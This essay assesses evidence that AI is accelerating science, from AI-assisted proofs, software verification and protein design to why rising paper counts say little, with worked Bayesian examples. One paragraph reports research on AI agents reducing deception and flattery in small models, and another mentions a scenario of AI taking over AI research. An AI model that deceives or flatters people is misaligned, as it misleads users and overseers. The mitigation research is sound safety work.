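Polished writing isn't a reliable guide to the quality of research either. Kusumegi and colleagues worried about fluent AI prose that hides weak science, but bad prose can also hide a major result. Alpöge used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that mathematicians can consistently do calculus with complex numbers on it. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the nearly 100-page paper was very poorly written.

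More papers would help in some of these cases. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, so the many published theorems that assumed it no longer depend on an unproven assumption. But they can't yet explain why it is true, so the proof has so far added little on the account of progress that puts understanding first. *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises an essay predicting that mathematicians will spend more of their time interpreting such results. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already written a walkthrough of the invariant subspace proof, which contains no new theorem but may be the paper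 that lets other people use the result.

### Checking proofs and software

Models can also check work that people have already done. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, and a community project to translate it into Lean had been under way since 2024.

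Formalisation may benefit new papers more than old ones. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, the computer scientist Traytel (2026) had Claude formalise the main theorem of a financial mathematics paper that was not yet published. The work took three weeks and over 100,000 lines. Traytel, who claims to know almost nothing about the subject, contributed mostly encouragement. If this becomes routine, referees of mathematics papers could stop checking for errors and judge only whether the theorem is interesting. Few other sciences could do the same, because no program can tell from a manuscript whether an experiment took place.

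Software is one field that could provide such evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which they describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. People once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

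The new proofs can be quite narrow, so we can't conclude that Claude did 123 times as much. One shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Developers also have to adopt the corrected code, and someone has to update the proofs whenever the code changes. Still, many projects now have proofs that almost none could afford before, which is a real gain in reliable knowledge.

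### Designing proteins

In biology, answers proposed by a computer need to be confirmed in the laboratory. OpenAI (2026) reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that a general-purpose model designed new proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

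Even an 11% success rate is useful. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Independence is an optimistic assumption because some targets are much harder than others, but a team may now be able to get a first candidate from a single small batch.

Binding is an early step towards a drug. Researchers then have to show that the protein does something useful once attached, that it doesn't bind to other molecules, and that it survives in the body. Manufacturing, animal tests and human trials follow. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a competition that will test over 5,000 designs in the laboratory. If 11% of those bound, there would be about 550 new binders but far fewer places for them in animal studies or clinical trials. As in the bottleneck models, faster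 design would then do little to increase the number of new medicines.

In the same project, just under four weeks of work by Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times faster. This may help more laboratories than any single protein would, although it saves only computing time.

### Research on AI

If AI speeds up research on AI, later systems could speed up the rest of science, so forecasters watch this field closely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Few of the other cases offer such a direct comparison with people on real research. But each failure was already well understood and came with a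 score, so the agents could try many methods and keep the best. Someone still has to test whether the methods work on the largest models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers. This progress is extremely fast, but a time horizon doesn't measure how much research gets done. A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the time saved depends on how easily people can tell whether it succeeded.

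Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of model capability had kept rising at the same rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% took no human time and the rest took as much as ever, the same staff could make about 14% more changes. The true increase is probably larger, because steering a change takes less time than writing it. However, writing code is only part of AI research.

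Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. Each improvement could be getting harder to find, as happened with computer chips, and AI may be what kept the index rising at its old rate. The situation may also have changed with newer models since the October report. But the report deserves more weight, because it relied on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking generally and has products to promote.

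### Successes without a denominator

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom mention how many the models attempted. If one company's model attempted 1,000 open problems and another's attempted ten, and each solved five, the announcements would look the same. But the second model would be much more likely to solve the next problem.

The total number of attempts is unknown, but this hardly matters for judging how much AI has already contributed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid however many other attempts had failed. The total does matter for predicting what AI will do next, or for judging whether it does equally well in fields with no announced results.

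Some apparent successes also turn out to be results that were already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, then withdrew the post when it emerged that the model had found existing solutions in the literature (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026).

Lists of problems drawn up in advance are a better test. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues about 1,000 Erdős problems. The Decoder reports an estimate that about 380 of them had solutions by September 2025, and that people, AI or both together solved roughly 50 more during early 2026. That is about 8% of those still open, and several of the solved problems were no harder than challenging homework. Anyone who followed only the announcements would probably have guessed a higher share. These figures predate the much stronger models of the summer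 and autumn.

A challenge can also set the question in advance. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the former physicist von Hippel (2026) dared AI companies to carry out an enormous calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics. He had attempted similar work and expected the computation itself to be the obstacle. Claude completed it within about a month. No company chose the problem to suit its model, although Anthropic would have been less likely to publish a post on its website about a challenge that AI had failed.

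The most impressive list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of them in the first 26 years. AI then helped to settle two more, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, between September and November 2026. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year would be about 1 in 1,400. One solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate were three times higher, the chance would be only about 1 in 160. Nobody picked these problems with AI in mind, so selective reporting can't explain the two new solutions.

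The list is still biased because mathematicians wrote it. AI's successes cluster in fields where answers are easy to check, and the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case. Anyone with algebra software can confirm that the map in Alpöge's post meets the conjecture's condition and sends different points to the same place. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. An AI-written theory of why a city's crime rate fell might be just as good, but nobody could confirm that overnight, or perhaps ever. Famous AI results are therefore scarce in such fields partly because results there are hard to check, and only partly because of AI's limits.

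### The materials study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide the evidence these success stories lack. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials and randomized the order in which teams received it. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, leading to 39% more patent filings and 17% more new products. Two prominent MIT economists, including Acemoglu, praised the study publicly.

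In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper, so the paper's numbers should not be used as evidence.

The study was attractive because it counted results instead of papers, included the scientists who discovered nothing, and compared people with and without the tool. The effects were large but not absurd, and they agreed with what many readers already expected. But nobody outside could check them, because the company was anonymous and the data were private. Anyone with a good computer can rerun a Lean proof, even of a surprising theorem, whereas readers of a productivity study depend on the author's honesty and on whoever can inspect the records. Readers should therefore have been more suspicious of a convenient finding from a single unnamed company.

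Without that study, the evidence that AI produces more laboratory results consists mostly of individual cases like the protein designs. Companies could provide broader evidence by letting independent researchers audit what happens when they introduce AI tools.

### How far the acceleration reaches

In mathematics, the case for acceleration is strong. Problems that had been open for decades were solved within months of each other, Lean confirmed several of the proofs, and some of the problems come from a list that predates AI. But the acceleration is in solving problems that people had already stated. Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions deserve attention, and a list of solved problems doesn't record that work. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* carried the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs", which suggests that explaining results has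 already become slower than proving them.

The evidence from theoretical computer science and cryptography looks similar, but there are fewer cases. In AI research, models have become far more capable and have beaten people on some well-defined problems, but the one company that published a measurement of its overall pace found no clear change. The protein designs show that the early steps of a long process have become faster.

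Speeding up science as a whole would take much more than this. If AI made results arrive ten times faster in fields with 3% of researchers, and nothing changed elsewhere, science would produce 27% more results, counting every result equally. All of the increase would be in those fields. A cancer patient or a climate scientist would notice only if the new results were useful to them. Some will be, since most sciences use Fourier transforms and software, but finding an application for an abstract theorem can take decades.

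Medicine could have a list like the Millennium list, made up of diseases that had no effective treatment in, say, 2020. Treatments that succeed in trials would count as progress, but a protein that a model designed in November 2026 is probably years away from its first trial.

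## Using paper counts in forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

New treatments take years to reach patients, so forecasters have to judge AI's effect on science from earlier signs. Paper counts are among the earliest. Three prominent views of the coming years differ on how fast science will move, but none treats a rise in papers as evidence of acceleration.

### Three views of what comes next

The best-known forecast is by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues place this towards the optimistic end of the range of opinion. The 5 to 10 years begin only once there is "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Nobody had such a system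 when the papers of 2023 to 2025 were written, so those papers can't do much to confirm or refute the forecast.

Amodei estimates that about one major advance a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives over half of biology's progress. He argues from the history of discoveries that such advances could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

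If major advances account for half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, biology speeds up by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years. That is fast enough for the slowest version of the forecast, but the faster versions require the rest of biology to speed up too, as Amodei expects. The historical argument also relies only on successes, which weakens it. We notice the delay with CRISPR because someone eventually made it work, and we forget the leads that looked just as promising but failed.

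The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on research into AI itself. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means roughly that an AI company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

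METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced this forecast the most. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

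This is much more direct evidence of acceleration than any paper count, but it is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own research the month before.

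The group's regular model doesn't use paper counts either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, base it on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In a simple version, uplift minus one doubles every five months. Kokotajlo starts from an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and assumes that AI could replace a leading company's software engineers at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that level in May 2028.

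That date depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to September 2027.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

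Blekhman compares AI's effect on science to the effect of computers on the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work. If science follows the same course, its gains from AI could also be large but late. Mathematics is a counterexample, since AI has solved famous problems there without universities having to reorganise first.

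Amodei lists many of the same obstacles as Kapoor and colleagues, including slow-growing cells, missing data and the legal requirements for trials. They disagree mainly about how quickly very capable AI could find ways around them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, but a software company has far fewer such obstacles than a hospital.

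Paper counts can't settle this disagreement, because the number of papers could double under any of the three views. Researchers can write faster whether or not anything else in science speeds up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite paper counts as evidence that output no longer tracks progress.

### How much should doubled counts change a forecast?

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change a belief:

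odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to the hypothesis that AI has at least doubled the rate of progress in some field. The odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

The forecaster then learns that the field's paper count has doubled. Suppose the probability of this doubling was 0.95 if progress has accelerated and 0.85 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12, so the odds of acceleration rise to 0.75 and its probability rises from 40% to 43%.

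Suppose the forecaster learns instead that researchers have solved far more of the field's long-standing problems than usual. If the probability of this is 0.5 with acceleration and 0.05 without it, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the same initial belief rises to 87%. Even with acceleration, this result was less likely than a doubling of paper counts, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be so unlikely without acceleration.

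Paper counts would have been more informative if they hadn't doubled. Under the same assumptions, the probability of their not doubling was 0.05 with acceleration and 0.15 without it, so the forecaster's belief in acceleration would have fallen from 40% to 18%.

All these probabilities are illustrative. One way to choose them is to imagine 100 fields where AI has made writing easier but hasn't sped up the research, and estimate how many would see their paper counts double. The estimate should be high if researchers in those fields have unpublished results and career reasons to publish them. It should be lower if each paper needs a year of telescope observations. Over the long run, paper counts have grown much faster than progress, which is another reason not to set the estimate too low.

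Forecasters who count solved problems can start from the rate at which people solved them before AI. At that rate, the probability of two Millennium Prize Problems being solved in one year would be far below 0.05. But the rate is based on a single solved problem, so a forecaster might choose 0.05 to allow for error. It also helps to list the problems and define what would count as a jump before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever problems AI happened to solve.

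The table shows what happens to the 40% belief under different assumptions.

| Observation | Probability with acceleration | Probability without it | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper count doubles | 0.95 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Paper count doubles | 1.00 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Paper count doubles | 0.95 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Jump in solved problems | 0.50 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Jump in solved problems | 0.50 | 0.05 | 87% |
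| Jump in solved problems | 0.50 | 0.15 | 69% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the probability that paper counts would double without acceleration. If that probability is 85%, doubled counts can't raise the belief in acceleration above 44%, even if real acceleration were certain to produce them. Someone who puts it at only 50% should update more, but would have to explain why easier writing so often fails to raise output. The starting belief matters too. A forecaster who began at 10% would move to 11% after seeing the paper counts, or to 53% after seeing the solved problems.

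The result also depends on how broad the hypothesis is. Solved problems in mathematics are strong evidence of acceleration in mathematics, but AI could transform mathematics without changing most laboratories much. For the hypothesis that science as a whole has accelerated, the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.4. The 40% belief would then rise to 57% instead of 87%.

### Where writing gains belong in a model

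The original adopter estimate for arXiv, a 36.2% gain, measures papers rather than discoveries, is probably inflated, and describes a one-off change. It therefore doesn't justify multiplying the rate of discovery by 1.362 in a forecast. Mistaking it for a yearly improvement would make the forecast rate of discovery 22 times higher after a decade.

The time that AI saves on writing is a better input to a forecast than the rise in paper counts. If writing takes 25% of the work behind a paper and AI cuts the writing time by 40%, researchers can do the work of about 11% more people. In the growth equation that Agrawal and colleagues use, this would be a one-time increase of up to 11% in the number of scientists, with no change in research productivity. If researchers spent half the saved time on administration, the increase would be about half as large.

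Even that could be too high for projects that consist mostly of waiting. Blekhman points out that if reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

Faster writing, like faster coding, is a speed-up in one task, and forecasters of AI research already separate such speed-ups from those in research labour as a whole and in overall progress. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up in coding at 2, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, which includes tasks where AI helps less. The speed-up in overall progress should be smaller still, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. For example, if progress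 rose only with the square root of labour, staff would have to become 2.9 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. If a model includes an 11% gain from faster writing, and the forecaster then applies a further 25% gain because adopters publish more, the combined gain is 39%, but the extra papers may partly result from the faster writing. Adding a writing gain to survey estimates of how much more productive AI makes people creates the same problem, because respondents have presumably already included AI's help with writing.

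Forecasters can make a similar mistake when updating beliefs, by counting the same evidence more than once. If easier writing explains rising arXiv totals, rising conference submissions and higher output among AI adopters, the three are closer to one piece of evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, that evidence should raise a 40% belief only to about 50%. A forecaster who gives each of the three a ratio of 1.5 and multiplies them would raise it to 69%.

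### Correcting for the age of the evidence

The main preprint data on adopters end in June 2024, so they mostly describe researchers using models from 2023 and early 2024. The time horizons METR measures for AI models have lengthened greatly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A study's publication date can hide how old the models were, so forecasters should note which models its subjects could have used.

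*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), shows that extrapolating from old systems can lead to serious errors. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

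The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium kind, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

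Todd blames part of this on hedging. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. A forecaster who averages adopter studies from 2023 with evidence from 2026 would make much the same compromise.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario was still one of the most accurate forecasts Todd considered.

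The group has also changed its dates often. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had continued the fast trend. By August, his median was November 2027. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but anyone who relies on such a forecast should expect it to change again.

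Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by now, but they correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment. Similarly, AI's scientific abilities could exceed forecasts while new medicines arrive roughly when expected. It is therefore safer to forecast AI's abilities and its effects separately.

A model of research should apply the age correction to the time saved on each task. In the earlier example, cutting the time for both writing and data analysis by 40% raised output by 26%. If newer AI models cut it by 80%, output would rise by 69%, far more than faster writing alone could achieve. So a forecaster who expects much more from newer AI models has to say which other tasks they will speed up.

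Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The evidence is much more recent than the adopter data, but it comes from one company over a short period, and a small difference in a compounding rate soon makes a large difference to the forecast.

### What weak papers say about AI's abilities

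A surge in weak papers is mostly evidence about what researchers gain from publishing, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from it that AI can't do research. Authors under pressure to publish will use AI writing tools to produce more papers whether or not the same tools could make a discovery. The formulaic health-survey papers had begun to multiply before ChatGPT came out.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can do original research in a field, and that the probability of dilution is 80% if it can and 90% if it can't. Observing dilution would lower the 40% only to 37%.

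A direct test of whether AI can do research is much more informative than paper counts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computers for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

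The agents did all the engineering for two papers without help. Both would have added to a paper count, but the authors rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else.

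Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, so the problem wasn't confined to one model. But both models date from the middle of 2026 or earlier, and the team plans to test newer ones. The result is good evidence that those two models struggled with open-ended AI research, but weaker evidence about newer models.

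Acceptances of AI-written papers can mislead in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many cheaply generated papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accept. At a conference with a 27% acceptance rate, ten average papers would yield two or three acceptances.

### Better indicators

Forecasters can replace paper counts with measures that are closer to scientific progress, but the best one varies by field. The lags below are rough estimates.

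| Field | Best indicator | Lag | Main weakness | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Long-standing problems solved | Days to months | Misses new concepts and questions | Later use in other proofs or software |
| Laboratory biology, chemistry and materials | Time from idea to tested result | Months to a few years | Falls if researchers choose easier projects | Replicated findings |
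| Psychology, economics and other social sciences | Replicated findings | One to several years | Few teams repeat earlier studies | Later use in policy or practice |
| Medicine and engineering | Use in treatments or products | Often a decade or more in medicine | Also depends on regulation, cost and demand | Time from idea to tested result |

Counting solved problems is a good way to measure progress in mathematics, where software can check many of the answers, but it works less well in other fields. Biologists, for example, can seldom state a problem precisely enough for everyone to agree on whether it has been solved.

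In laboratory sciences, the time from idea to tested result includes delays that paper counts don't reflect, such as waiting for animals, instruments or approval. But researchers could shorten the average by avoiding slow experiments. Forecasters can reduce this problem by timing one kind of project, for example from choosing a protein target to confirming in the laboratory that a new molecule binds to it. They should also track how many such projects laboratories finish, because a laboratory can double its output by running twice as many at once without finishing any of them sooner.

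Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding holds up. It can also make paper counts more useful:

sound findings = papers × share that replicate

Suppose a field's output rises from 1,000 papers a year to 1,500, and teams try to replicate a random sample of studies from each period. If the share that replicates falls from 50% to 40%, the number of sound findings rises from 500 to 600 a year, a 20% increase from 50% more papers. This measure still counts trivial and important findings equally, but it would distinguish a rise in reliable knowledge from a rise in unreliable papers.

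Such samples are rare, partly because authors often don't share what others need. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, which found that 93% didn't. Even when the files are available, mistakes can be easy to miss. Another study they cite found spreadsheet errors in one in five genetics papers, such as gene names that Excel had turned into dates. AI agents could make it much less work to rerun an analysis and catch errors like these, but researchers would still have to recruit new patients to test whether a finding holds in them.

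Use in treatments or products is the measure closest to what most people want from science, but also the slowest. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI cuts the design stage from two years to two months, patients still wait more than eight years. In the meantime, forecasters can follow drugs through each stage of testing. A rise in the number of drugs entering human trials would show that the early stages had sped up, and a steady or rising success rate in those trials would suggest that the extra drugs were as good as the earlier ones.
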